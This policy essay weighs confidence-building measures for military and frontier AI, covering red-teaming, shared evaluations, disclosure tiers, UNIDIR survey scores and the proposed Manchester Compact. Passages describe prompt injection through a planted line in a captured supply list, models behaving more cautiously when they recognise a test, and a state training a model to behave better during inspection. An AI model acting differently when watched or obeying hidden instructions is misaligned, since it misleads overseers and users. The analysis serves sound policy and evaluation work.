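A developer usually starts with a trained model and a list of worries. One worry might be that a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. Chemists write questions that separate textbook knowledge from practical help. Testers ask the model these questions, using every technique they know to get its best answers, since a poor score might only mean that they asked badly. They may also give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each group gets. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, tests whether people can get around the refusals, and publishes some of the results in a system card.

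Red-teaming is the less scripted part of this work and, according to Shoker and colleagues, requires little background in machine learning. A chemist who has never written code may find more problems than a programmer would.

A navy can finish testing a system against its requirements, but red-teaming has no clear end point, because a red team that finds nothing may have missed something. It may also have avoided the most dangerous subjects. Shoker and colleagues report that many laboratories avoid trouble with American arms-export rules by red-teaming only with information those rules don't control.

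### What a pass leaves out

In a hypothetical case, an air force uses a language model to schedule aircraft repairs. Its testers try the model on two thousand past schedules and find that it does better than the staff. They don't test whether it can write malicious code, because that isn't part of the job. The developer's evaluators did test for this and were satisfied with the result, but they had no reason to check whether the model knows how long an engine change takes. Both teams can truthfully report a pass, but a rival that sees only one report learns nothing about what the other team tested.

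The two practices overlap in places. The Pentagon's search for emergent behaviour goes beyond the written requirements, although the directive applies only to weapons. Some faults matter in both settings. One is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a captured supply list might contain a line telling the model to leave one unit out of its summary. Military cyber testers and a developer's red team would both want to catch this, and could use many of the same tests.

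### What counts as a well-defined use

The Political Declaration, whose text the U.S. State Department negotiated, calls for military AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for states to test them within those uses. This is easy to apply to a patrol drone. For a general-purpose model, a state could read it in at least three ways:

- The model itself needs a defined use. No frontier model could then qualify, since developers build them to handle almost any request.
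- The application needs a defined use. A tool that schedules repairs would qualify, even though the model inside it can also write poetry.
- A broad description is enough. "Assisting staff" would then count, and so would the purposes listed for ChatGPT on the Pentagon's portal, which include planning and mission operations.

Defining the use of the application is the most sensible approach, because it gives testers something definite to test without ruling out every frontier model. It does not fit the Declaration's text perfectly, because states are also supposed to ensure that capabilities "are designed and engineered" for their intended functions, and the company that built the model designed it mostly for other customers.

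A practical check is whether a tester could write down in advance an answer that would count as a failure. Anyone can recognise that sending trucks over a bridge that cannot carry them is a failure. "Assisting staff" has no such clear failure, so a general chat window on an officer's computer would probably not pass this check, however the ministry described it.

Even when a model's use is well defined, an endorsing state could test it thoroughly within that use and never look for other abilities. The Declaration's measure on safeguards helps a little, since it mentions detecting unintended consequences, but it does not include a search for other abilities before the model enters service. A joint text could close this gap by requiring an armed force to obtain the developer's evaluation of the exact version of a general-purpose model before using it, and to repeat the relevant parts if anyone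 had altered the model's safeguards.

### What states and companies could share

CNAS recommends considering public commitments to testing because militaries could enter a race in which each cuts its tests short for fear that the other will field a weapon first. It suggests that similar pressure to reach the market made accidents with self-driving cars more likely. A commitment can slow such a race only if the rival believes it, so a government needs to offer some evidence.

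Published procedures show a little about how a state tests its weapons. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, Scharre (2023) noticed that testing no longer had to "ensure" that weapons would perform as required, but only to "provide sufficient confidence" that they would, and called this a softer requirement. An analyst in Beijing could have made the same comparison from public documents. A diplomat could then ask about that specific change, although the new wording does not show that American testers became less careful.

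The directive was the workshop's example of a published approval procedure, but its scope is too narrow for a joint list. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed craft and anything else that is not a weapon, so it would not cover most planning tools or a model that summarises intelligence. A state could publish a similar procedure for those uses, naming the office that approves a model, the tests the model must pass and the changes that trigger a new review. This would do more to connect the two lists than another statement about weapons.

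A procedure also lasts only as long as the government supports it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. States that exchange procedures should therefore also promise to explain changes, preferably before a rival finds them and guesses at the reason.

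The same memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. This makes the "intended uses" section of an American system card a poor guide to what American forces do with the model. A card for defence use would also cover overreliance, as the workshop proposed. An army could measure this by giving officers a hundred summaries, planting a serious error in twenty of them, and counting how many the officers catch. If they catch nineteen in the morning and eleven at the end of a night shift, using the same model is riskier at night. Such scores would be useful to an attacker, so a public card could state that the army runs these tests and describe the training that follows, and leave the scores to a confidential version.

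Allies have already tried joint testing. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024. Rivals would have more trouble, because a joint test can give visitors access to the model and the computers around it, and they could tamper with either. Rivals might start with a model that anyone can download, since neither side would be exposing anything. Shoker and colleagues suggest that the UN's disarmament research institute could host a red-teaming exercise connected with the talks on autonomous weapons, and a downloadable model would suit that exercise too.

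Shared lists of requests to refuse would mainly help small developers that cannot afford a large group of outside experts. The lists protect only against dangers that someone has already identified, so they would not stop a model from explaining a toxic compound that nobody had thought to list.

### The danger of helping a rival

The CNAS objection to helping a rival with testing is awkward because the help does harm when it succeeds. A navy that learns to test its drones properly will lose fewer of them, trust them with harder missions and win more fights with them.

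Sharing evaluations can more directly help someone build a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a scored test for a dangerous ability lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. A laboratory building a hacking model could run the test after each round of training and keep whatever raised the score. Testing can also expose weaknesses on the tester's own side, because researchers may need to know where a country's power grid is weak to judge how much damage a model could do to it.

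CNAS suggests sharing how the testing process works but not the technical details, to limit how much the information helps a rival. For example, anyone can download the Pentagon's directive, but a country that copied every step would still need test ranges, data and trained staff. Sharing only the process also limits the reassurance, because a rival can read that three officials must approve a weapon but not whether they have ever rejected one.

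Governments can also cooperate on subjects where knowledge about safety adds little capability, as the United States did when it shared the designs of early nuclear locks. Among evaluations, Bucknall and colleagues regard tests for false or biased answers as less sensitive than tests of cyber attack capabilities. They also see less risk in sharing general software for running tests and in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor a model. Negotiators would still have to check each case, because work on safety can also add capability. For example, training a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly is a common safety technique, but it also improves performance.

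CNAS leaves open whether an adversary with reliable AI is more dangerous than one whose AI has accidents. The answer depends on the system:

- If a rival's early-warning software mistakes a satellite launch for a nuclear attack, everyone is in danger, so both sides gain from better testing.
- If a rival's anti-ship missile misses, the ship's crew will be grateful, and their government has no reason to help fix it.
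- If a rival's patrol drone is unreliable, that is welcome in a war but alarming in peacetime, when it might open fire by mistake.

Two governments could share tests of whether the drone stops on command and stays on its own side of a border, while keeping tests of its aim to themselves. Negotiators would probably make more progress by sorting tests according to what happens when the system fails than by arguing in general about whether to help a rival.

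### Why even honest results can mislead

Two governments might agree to exchange results as well as procedures, but Bucknall and colleagues note that a model's score may be too high because its training data overlapped with the test. Sharing the questions makes this more likely, since they can end up in the next model's training data by accident or on purpose. A government that shares its best test may therefore get only one informative result from it.

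More troubling, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Chupilkin's 2026 experiment on decisions about war, a single sentence announcing an alignment test made all twenty models less willing to fight. The experiment does not show how often models would recognise a test without being told. But many evaluations are easy to spot because they use invented companies, tidy documents and an obvious opportunity to misbehave. A model that notices these signs could appear more cautious in a test than it is in actual use.

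A government could also produce this effect deliberately. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it, and an army could similarly train a model to behave better when foreign inspectors test it.

Testers can reduce the problem by running each test twice, once in its usual form and once disguised as ordinary work. If the results differ, the rival should see both and rely little on either. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early versions of secure test environments that keep the test data private. These might let one government test another's model without revealing the questions, but they would not stop the model from detecting that it was being tested. Exchanged results are therefore more useful to rivals for raising questions than for proving that a system is safe.

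### A planning tool that uses a public model

In this invented case, a company sells a model to the public, and an army uses it in a tool that plans supply routes. Staff enter the roads, bridges, fuel stocks and deadlines. The model proposes three plans with reasons, and an officer picks one. The company reports in its system card that the model refuses requests about explosives and could not break into well-defended networks in tests.

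The army replays three hundred past exercises and finds that the tool plans as well as experienced staff. After this test, the company removes some of the model's refusals because it keeps refusing to schedule ammunition trucks. Engineers also connect the tool to the live logistics network because its plans go out of date within hours.

Nobody has tested the army's system in its current form. The company tested a model with all its refusals and no access to a military network, and the army tested route planning before the changes. Before the tool goes into service, someone should repeat the company's hacking tests on the altered model inside a copy of the army's network, and the army should repeat its planning tests.

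A neighbouring rival has a different concern. One morning the tool picks the shortest route, which runs close to the border, and forty fuel trucks set off along it. To the rival, this looks like preparation for an invasion. It would help the rival to know that software proposes such movements, even without knowing how good the software is at planning. It would also help to know that a senior officer must approve any plan that brings a convoy within thirty kilometres of the border.

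The army could therefore disclose different things to three kinds of reader:

| Reader | What the army or the company discloses | What the reader could check | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The system card, the army's approval procedure, and the fact that it uses general-purpose models to plan supplies | Repeat some of the company's tests on the public model; compare old and new versions of the procedure | That the army follows the procedure, and how far its model differs from the public one |
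| An ally | The model's version and altered refusals, the test designs and results, and how often officers missed planted errors | Try its own routes and planted errors at a secure site; repeat the hacking tests | That the army uses the same version in the field |
| A rival | Everything the public sees, the border rule, a contact for questions, notice of new kinds of use, and a digital fingerprint of the test report | Watch a demonstration; see whether convoys near the border fit the explanations it receives; check the report against the fingerprint after an accident | That the demonstration matches the real tool, and that the report was honest |

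A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single word of the file changes the code. If a convoy later crossed the border by mistake, the army could show the rival its test report, and the rival could confirm that nobody had rewritten it after the accident. Taking a separate fingerprint of each chapter would let the army reveal its tests of the border rule without revealing its ammunition tests.

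The demonstration could borrow an idea from the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, those aircraft carry only certified sensors whose resolution the parties fixed in advance. For the planning tool, both sides would agree on an imaginary map and on what the visitors may see. The visitors could watch the tool stop and wait for approval near a border, but the map would be too simple to show how well it plans.

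Governments should not share with a rival the test results they give an ally, because anyone who knows which errors officers miss also knows how to fool them. Some governments will not want to tell even their own public that they use such models. They could still tell the rival in confidence, since the rival is most likely to misinterpret the trucks.

Every disclosure should also state the model version and expire when the company or the army changes the model. If the company replaces the model in March, the results of tests an ally ran in January no longer apply to the tool in use.

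## Choosing between one list, two lists and a shared core

The planning tool needed disclosures from both an army and a company, so anyone drafting an agreement has to decide whether one text can cover both. Puscas's 2024 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that it can, at least in principle, because its list of possible measures covers any use of AI that affects international security, inside or outside the armed forces.

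### The UNIDIR list and survey

The list has ten headings, with sixteen options for carrying them out. At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR invited a small group of states, drawn from every UN regional group, to a closed workshop. Delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning its political feasibility, and on impact, meaning the good it would do. The table gives the average scores.

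| Heading | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National AI strategies | Promise publicly to write one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Share good practice in writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2. Definitions and standards for AI safety | Exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | A new international forum | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 3. Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish how the reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
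| | Pay for training of reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4. Talks between militaries | Discuss scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Discuss uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 5. Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity | Support it at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Track II exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 6. Measures for particular uses of AI | Agree on high-risk uses and principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
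| 7. Autonomous weapons | A code of conduct | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 8. Testing and evaluation | Share good practice | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 9. Non-proliferation and misuse | Strengthen controls at home | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | Bring experts together and raise awareness in other forums | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10. A UN expert group on these measures | Set one up | 2.5 | 2.7 |

National strategies scored highest for acceptability, probably because they require little of a government, as Puscas suggests. Agreement on high-risk uses scored highest for impact but lower for acceptability, perhaps because it could lead to a political commitment. Talks between militaries scored well on both, and they commit a state only to talking. New institutions scored worst. Puscas thinks some states feared duplication or lacked staff for more meetings, and someone at the workshop warned about "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

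A measure's acceptability seems to have depended less on its subject than on what it would commit a state to. The five options directly about weapons or armed forces average 3.2 for acceptability, and the other eleven average 3.3. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a joint text.

The results are only mildly encouraging because the survey was so small. UNIDIR calls them illustrative, and a gap of a tenth of a point means little. The workshop also kept its participants anonymous, so the scores don't show what the US, Chinese or Russian governments would accept.

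In a forum that works by consensus, one delegate could also block an option with a high average score. If nineteen delegates gave an option 4 and one gave it 1, the average would be 3.85, higher than any in the table. Some scores may also be tactical. A state that wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might give a code of conduct a low score because it could weaken the case for the treaty. The delegates scored each option separately, so nobody learned whether they would sign a text that combined them.

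The delegates' low score of 2.5 for an expert group was a poor guide to how many new forums the UN would start, which is a further reason for caution. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions as adding a new forum on military AI, and ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported another UN effort in October. Neither is the expert group that the delegates scored.

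The list also joins the two subjects partly by leaving out the companies and what they know, which makes a single list much easier to write. Nearly all its options are for states. It contains no system cards and no hotline, and it includes red-teaming only as something for experts to discuss. Yet private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails, as Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, points out.

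### Three ways to arrange the measures

A government that does want the companies' knowledge has three main options.

| Design | Who signs | What companies do | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | The same states for everything, once their defence and civilian ministries agree | Advise their governments and supply information | Every delegation needs both military and civilian experts | One defence dispute holds up everything |
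| Two lists with common definitions and cross-notification | Defence ministries sign one; civilian ministries, and perhaps companies, sign the other | Carry out much of the frontier list and report to their governments | Two sets of meetings, and staff to pass messages between them | Military use of a commercial model falls between the lists |
| A shared core with a military annex and a frontier annex | Every state signs the core and chooses its annexes | Support the frontier annex in a parallel pledge | More drafting, and arguments about where each measure belongs | States sign a vague core and ignore the annexes |

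One list would leave the fewest gaps. It would also allow bargains across subjects, such as notice of drone patrols in return for information about a new model.

The first difficulty with a single list is membership. Participants in the UNIDIR workshop warned that malicious actors could move to countries without constraints, so measures against misuse need many members. Rules for encounters between drones need only the states whose drones meet. A single list would probably have too many members to agree on drone rules quickly, or too few to stop malicious actors from moving elsewhere. Shoker and colleagues count smaller negotiations among the advantages of confidence-building measures, because fewer parties spend less time and money bargaining.

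A single list could also let a defence dispute stall civilian cooperation. Russia's opposition weakened the plan for rules by 2028 that came out of the November talks on autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If the same text had covered frontier models, that opposition could have delayed incident reports on them too.

However, civilian AI can be just as divisive. Within days of those talks, a UN committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after American and EU objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). By contrast, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new law on autonomous weapons, reports that 163 states have supported a General Assembly resolution on them (*163 states support UNGA resolution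 on autonomous weapons*). Many of those states have no such weapons to give up, so the resolution was easy for them to support. Separate texts would keep disputes over one subject out of talks on the other, but states would still disagree about civilian AI.

Puscas describes how states in talks on outer space struggled to balance openness against national security, and took so long over their plans that commercial operators began defining best practices themselves to protect their investments. AI developers would probably do the same if governments stalled. The result might be good practice, but a rival government would have had no say in it and no official to complain to.

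Keeping two lists is the quickest way to start, and it suits Washington and Beijing, which are already setting up an AI channel and a separate military memorandum. The two lists could share only a few definitions. Workshop participants noted that states had developed measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon was. The two governments could handle cross-notification with the forwarding rule described earlier for incident messages.

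Double reporting could also lead a state to contradict itself. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to submit forms about their laboratories and research. Puscas finds that few do so consistently, and that some submit wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies have not coordinated. With two AI lists, a defence ministry and a civilian agency could easily send different accounts of the same accident, and a rival state might take an honest mistake for a lie.

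Having two lists also carries the greatest risk that neither will cover some military uses. Today's forums already leave this gap. Cross-notification would not close it, because no office would have a duty to record anything about a tool such as the supply planner. The definitions need to state which list applies when armed forces use a general-purpose model.

A shared core with annexes would let states accept different measures without negotiating a new agreement. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, works in a similar way. A state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols but can decline the others. A recent model for companies is the "AI Prosperity Compact", a parallel arrangement through which companies and research institutions voluntarily support the AI objectives in a G20 document published by the G20 Research Group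 (2026). Such a pledge would show a rival which developers had joined, though a company could leave at any time.

Annexes are also easier to update. CNAS notes that a century ago governments often foresaw the dangers of new weapons, such as poison gas, but wrote rules that worked badly once the technology matured. Experts could revise a frontier annex every year without renegotiating the core.

The most likely failure is a core so vague that everyone signs it without doing anything. Requiring each state to join at least one annex would help. Stating in the text that it does not replace treaty talks would also help, because Pakistan, the Non-Aligned Movement and others have insisted that confidence-building measures must not substitute for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

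The shared core is the best option for a text meant for many states. The United States and China should probably begin with two lists, because they already have two sets of officials at work, and later turn the common definitions and the forwarding rule into a core. One list works well as a menu for discussion, which is how UNIDIR used it.

### Sorting the measures

Three tests can decide where a measure belongs:

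- Does it depend on the model or on the weapon? A rule about how close a drone boat may come to a warship means nothing for a chatbot, and a list of requests to refuse means nothing for a torpedo. A hotline works for both.
- Can outsiders observe it? A core measure should leave something that rivals can see, such as a reply or a published document.
- Do the same people hold the information? If only an armed force or only a developer knows the answer, the measure belongs in the annex that those people will carry out.

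A measure belongs in the core if it works for any kind of AI, leaves a visible trace, and needs only information that a government office has or can quickly get. The table shows which measures on the CNAS and workshop lists pass these tests, and splits a few where only one half passes.

| Measure | Model or weapon? | Can outsiders observe it? | Who holds the information? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
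| Hotline | Neither | Yes, by whether anyone answers | Governments, after asking companies | Core |
| First alert about an incident | Neither | Partly, since victims discover some incidents themselves | Governments, after asking companies | Core |
| Signatures on official messages | Neither | Yes | Governments | Core |
| Track II dialogues and table-top exercises | Neither | Yes, by those who attend | Experts and officials from both fields | Core |
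| Public support for testing, and published approval procedures | Neither | The documents, but not the practice | Governments | Core |
| Full technical reports on model failures | Model | Rarely | Developers | Frontier annex |
| System cards, red-teaming and shared evaluations | Model | Rarely | Developers | Frontier annex |
| Watermarks on a model's output | Model | Partly | Developers | Frontier annex |
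| Shared civilian safety research | Mostly model | Mostly | Civilian scientists | Frontier annex |
| Rules for encounters, markings and military talks | Weapon | Behaviour yes, intentions no | Armed forces | Military annex |
| Norms, code of conduct and test standards for military AI | Weapon | Rarely | Defence ministries | Military annex |
| Off-limits areas | Weapon | Partly | Armed forces | Military annex |
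| Human control of nuclear launch | Weapon | No | Nuclear commanders | Military annex |
| Ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Weapon | Partly | Armed forces | Military annex |

Signatures on official messages are the clearest candidate for the core. They are a small measure and won't stop two drones from colliding, but they would be a sensible first step for governments that want to practise working together.

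Off-limits areas and the ban on uncrewed launch platforms belong in the military annex because neither really depends on AI. A submarine steered by radio from shore, with no AI on board, would still break the ban if it carried nuclear missiles. The off-limits rule that is easiest to check applies to every uncrewed craft, however it is steered. Observers would rely on radar and satellites to check it, and a model's developer would have nothing useful to tell them. Putting these measures in the core would also bring in disputes about territory and the legitimacy of nuclear weapons, and some states would refuse to sign the hotline agreement over them.

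Military use of a general-purpose model does not fit the tests. The supply-planning tool depends on both the model and the army, outsiders see only the trucks, and the company and the army each hold half of the information. The tool therefore belongs partly in each annex, and a state could leave most of this use uncovered by choosing its annexes carefully. To prevent this, the core should make one exception and require every state to declare the broad kinds of military work it uses general-purpose models for, such as logistics or intelligence summaries.

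Defence ministries will dislike this. If they refuse, the drafters should at least write down that the agreement does not cover such uses, so that nobody later assumes it does.

### A checklist, applied to the Manchester Compact

Puscas reproduces a test that a UN expert group published in 2013 for measures in outer space. The drafters of a measure answer the questions who, what, why, when and how, first for carrying it out and then for confirming that someone has done so. A version for AI needs a few additions:

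1. Who must act, and who can confirm that they have?
2. What must they do, and by when, in words that both sides understand in the same way?
3. Which accident or misunderstanding would this make less likely?
4. What must companies do, and whom do they tell?
5. Does the draft cover military use of general-purpose models, or name another text that does?
6. If one part stalls, can the rest go ahead?

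One proposal to try this on is the "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham described the plan on 30 November 2026, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The plan has four aims. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Since these aims are not yet a draft, the checklist is most useful for finding what the draft will need.

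The plan does well on the first question, because developers act and independent experts check what they do. But the announcement does not specify who would choose the experts. Britain is offering companies evaluations by its own AI Security Institute, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to accept them. Each country could instead appoint its own experts and exchange methods with the others.

"Quick to report incidents" is too vague for the second question. The same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill with a specific deadline, under which organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these could include a deadline and a definition of an incident.

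The third answer is mixed. The plan might well prevent accidents in which people lose control of a model, but it would do less to prevent misunderstandings between states. Developers would inform "governments and the public", but the plan doesn't mention alerting a foreign government whose networks an escaped agent had entered. A company could satisfy the compact by reporting such an escape to the British government while the Chinese government was still trying to work out who had attacked it. The draft should give every member a contact point for these alerts.

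So far the role of companies is voluntary. Burnham has asked them to be transparent and responsible. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. A long negotiation could therefore leave British companies without a new legal duty for years.

The largest gap is on the fifth question. The announcement does not mention armed forces, although its main principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", seems to include them. Britain is pursuing defence separately. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in September. For military uses, the compact could refer to the principles from the A Coruña summit, but neither the United States nor China signed them.

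Whether the compact could survive a partial failure depends on how Britain drafts it. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* notes that the G20 works by consensus, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The United States has already secured a rather different agreement, the "Carolina Principles" of September. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that these call for separate rules in each sector and no new regulatory bodies for AI. G20 leaders are due to adopt them in Florida in December. Britain could work within them by relying on existing testing institutes, but a new international inspectorate would contradict them.

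The fallback may be a smaller group of countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that would begin with technical standards. CNAS thinks a statement by like-minded countries can still have some value when the major powers do not all agree. But Britain and its partners would learn nothing about Chinese models from adopting common standards among themselves, and China would gain little reason to trust their models.

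Britain could reduce that risk by putting the standards in a frontier annex and offering a short core separately. The core would contain the contact points, a deadline for the first alert, and the declaration on military use. Washington and Beijing have already agreed in principle to alert each other about AI incidents, so they might accept the contact points and the deadline even if they rejected the standards. The declaration would be much harder to get, but Britain could start by publishing its own.
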